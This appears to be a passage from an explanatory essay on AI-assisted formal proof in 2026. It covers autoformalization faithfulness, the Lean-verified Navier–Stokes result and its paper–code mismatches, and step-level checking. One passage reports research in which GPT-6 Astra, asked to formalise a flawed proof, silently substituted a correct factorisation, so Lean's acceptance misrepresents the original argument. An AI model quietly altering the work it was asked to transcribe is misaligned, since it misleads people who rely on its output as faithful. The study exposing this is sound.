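*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) points out that researchers generally check whether a translation compiles or whether a later proof succeeds, and that a silent correction passes both tests. The paper proposes a round trip that locates the faulty stage of translation and repairs only that stage.

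Current models are poor at spotting bad translations. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models formal statements and the mathematical context needed to interpret them. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached an F1 of 47.8%, a score lowered by both missed defects and false alarms. It found every defect in only 4.5% of the statements that had at least two.

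### Computer-checked proofs in 2026

The same technology has supported some of the year's largest mathematical results. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that AI agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

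Lean was used only after the search, so it did not filter the agents' steps as they worked. Some of the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged surely contained bad steps, but this doesn't matter for the theorem because the finished formal proof has none.

The written proof is separate from the Lean code. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of OpenAI's paper with the code and finds that the two do not match. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, OpenAI's paper and the code establish different bounds by different arguments. The formal proof evidently works without the paper's stronger estimate, so it gives no assurance that the estimate is right, although Bastounis and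 colleagues do not claim that it is wrong.

They also show that translating a proof into Lean can correct a wrong step without anyone noticing. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true, but anyone who took Lean's acceptance as evidence that the original proof was valid would have been misled.

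They argue that translating the Lean proof back into English and comparing it with the original does not fully solve this, because the second translation could also be unfaithful. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. This result concerns the worst case, so a mathematician may still be able to confirm that a particular statement means what it should.

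Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already used Lean to verify a proof of breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, using a method that relied on an outside force. In November, they released a heavily AI-assisted proof for Navier–Stokes with no outside force and, with Matei Coiculescu, one for the Euler equations. Terence Tao explained in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) that both have computer-checkable versions.

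OpenAI claims that in December an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that are continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the main result of the six papers is proved in Lean.

In OpenAI's theorem, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it, while the November proof needs no force. "Lean has verified that Navier–Stokes breaks down" would describe both theorems. To find out what the computer has checked, someone still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

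### Filtering out bad steps

A structured task fails if any step is bad, but the same strictness makes it possible to filter out bad steps. If each step has to follow from earlier ones by known rules, a checker can stop at the first step that doesn't and have the model try again.

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a perfect checker is available. It can read whole derivations and send the model back to the beginning after a failure, or it can check each step as the model writes it and send back only that step:

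| Steps needed | Chance that one derivation is sound | Average steps written, restarting each time | Average steps written, redoing only bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 37% | 273 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | About 23 million | 1,010 |

A model has almost no chance of getting the thousand-step derivation right without a checker. Checking every step lets it finish correctly with about 1% more writing than a model that never made a mistake would need.

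The checker doesn't have to be perfect. If it misses one bad step in ten but never rejects a good one, an accepted 100-step derivation has about a 90% chance of being sound, compared with 37% without the checker. A critic that performed as GPT-4 did on graph colouring wouldn't work, because it would reject nearly every good step.

The calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that always gets a certain step wrong would be stuck there, though it would not deliver a false derivation. The calculation also assumes that valid steps lead to the goal. The models Saparov and He tested often wrote valid steps that did not, and an inference checker would approve them all.

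An answer check is a much weaker filter, and an answer recalled from memory may have no derivation to filter at all.

### Costs and gaps

Checks vary enormously in the computation and human time they need. Comparing the colours at the ends of 21 edges takes almost no computation. DeepSeekMath-V2 began its hardest problems with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses per problem, and then ran up to 16 rounds of revision. Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof added 17 hours to an 88-hour search that used about 130 billion output tokens. Comparing a written proof with its Lean version by hand is also slow and delicate work.

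In many fields, no amount of computing would be enough to check the steps, because they do not follow fixed rules. A search can establish that a legal case exists and what the judge wrote, but not whether a court should extend the ruling to a new situation. A doctor's working diagnosis may be reasonable given the current evidence and still be proved wrong by later test results.

Putting such reasoning into a formal language still leaves its premises unchecked. A user could enter "Korda directed *Casablanca*" in Lean as an axiom, and Lean would accept whatever followed from it. Similarly, a plan checker can confirm that every action in a Blocksworld plan obeys the listed rules, but if the rules for a real warehouse omit that one crate is too heavy to lift, the checker will accept a plan that requires lifting it.

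Most professional work mixes steps a program can check with steps it can't. In the valuation task from the Office Comprehension Benchmark, a search of the annual report would catch the invented revenue figure, and a spreadsheet could recalculate every ratio that depends on it. Neither could verify a forecast of the company's growth over the next ten years.
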